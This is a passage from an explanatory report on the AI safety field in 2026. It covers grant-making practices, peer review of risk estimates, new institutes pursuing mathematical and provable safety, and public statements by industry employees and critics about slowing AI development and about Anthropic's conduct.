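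The Survival and Flourishing Fund now consults nine outside organisations about grants that might do harm, but their opinions are not binding. Its organisers say they do not want to recommend work that would foreseeably "inflame and coarsen" public debate about AI. Most people would support that aim, but applying it lets a few individuals decide which criticism is too inflammatory to fund.

The wider research community has become less dependent on this circle. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers at the leading conferences had a known link to a safety organisation or funder. In 2026, only 150 of 954 did. Cremer and Kemp's criticism therefore applies less to technical safety research than it once did, but it still applies to estimates of catastrophic risk. A much smaller group produces those estimates, and few of the new conference papers address them.

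### Peer review

Much of the field's work appears as reports, preprints and online forum posts, without journal review. This lets researchers respond quickly to new AI models, which may be out of date before a journal accepts a paper about them. But an estimate stated with confidence can also circulate widely before anyone has checked the arithmetic.

Informal criticism sometimes works well. Readers found the mistake in LEAP's launch post, and the Forecasting Research Institute corrected it within weeks. The error in Houlden's model of pauses took much longer to come out, and by then people could have used the result. Readers are most likely to check work that is famous or controversial, so an obscure spreadsheet behind an important decision may get no review.

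Journal review would not catch everything either, since reviewers seldom rerun code. The reviews of Carlsmith's paper are a better model in some ways, because the reviewers gave their own probabilities for each premise and readers could see where they differed. Funders could routinely pay for reviews like these. They would have to let reviewers publish unfavourable reviews, and choose at least some reviewers who had no grants from them.

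Funders have also made speed a priority. Coefficient Giving now usually needs only one person besides the main investigator to approve a grant. It approved one $10 million grant 12 days after the first conversation. Fast decisions help when good projects are waiting, but they leave less time for someone to object.

### Newcomers in 2026

That $10 million will help Tsimerman establish the Mathematical AI Safety Institute, which he launched in September. The institute will develop "precise, robust, and reusable methods" for quantifying AI's risks, according to *Fields-winning Canadian math researcher launches AI safety institute* (Hemmadi, 2026). Tsimerman (2026) justifies the work in *We Don’t Know How AI Systems Work. Mathematics Can Help* by arguing that mathematics lets people understand a technology precisely and reproducibly.

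Gowers joined the institute's scientific advisory panel because he was unsure how worried to be and wanted more people to think about it. He points out that if mathematicians lowered the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, they would save more than eight million lives in expectation, though the 0.1 is only an illustration. Tsimerman himself thinks an international treaty to slow AI would probably do far more, especially in the short term.

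Mathematicians could help most with questions that have a definite answer, such as whether two definitions of control are equivalent or what a given test can prove, but they can't calculate the chance that governments will cooperate. The institute will bypass academic peer review to publish faster, according to Be Giant's *Canada’s star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence*. Skipping review matters less for proofs than it once did, because a computer can check them. An outside reader would be most useful for checking whether a proof's assumptions describe a real AI system, which a computer can't do.

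The Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI) also wants to make vague ideas exact. Its founders, who include cryptographers, hope to specify safety properties in advance and build systems that provably have them. RESI argues that testing can find failures but cannot show that an important kind of failure is absent. A third newcomer, Resolution, will do rigorous alignment research under Geoffrey Irving. Its $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving is the funder's largest for AI safety so far and 80 times the combined 2015 budgets of MIRI and the Oxford institute.

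### Public statements by insiders and critics

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warned that AI systems might soon improve faster than people could understand or control them. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to deliberately slow the automation of AI research, but did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

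The statement was an unusual form of dissent because its signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. It is good evidence that concern reaches the top of the industry, but it cannot be used to estimate how many employees share that concern, because nobody knows how many saw the statement and declined to sign. Employees may also have found it easier to sign something their bosses supported.

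A statement on 18 November was much more hostile. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, organised it. The signatories called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited Anthropic's decision in February to drop its promises to pause on its own if necessary. By the organisers' count, more than 1,000 people signed within a week, including the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and people who want AI to develop faster.

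Signatories with such different views probably disagree about how dangerous AI is, but they can still agree that Anthropic's conduct does not match its warnings. The employees' statement offers the partial defence that competition makes it very hard for any company to slow down alone. That defence would be more convincing if Anthropic published the conditions under which it would stop, and let an outside body judge whether they had been met.
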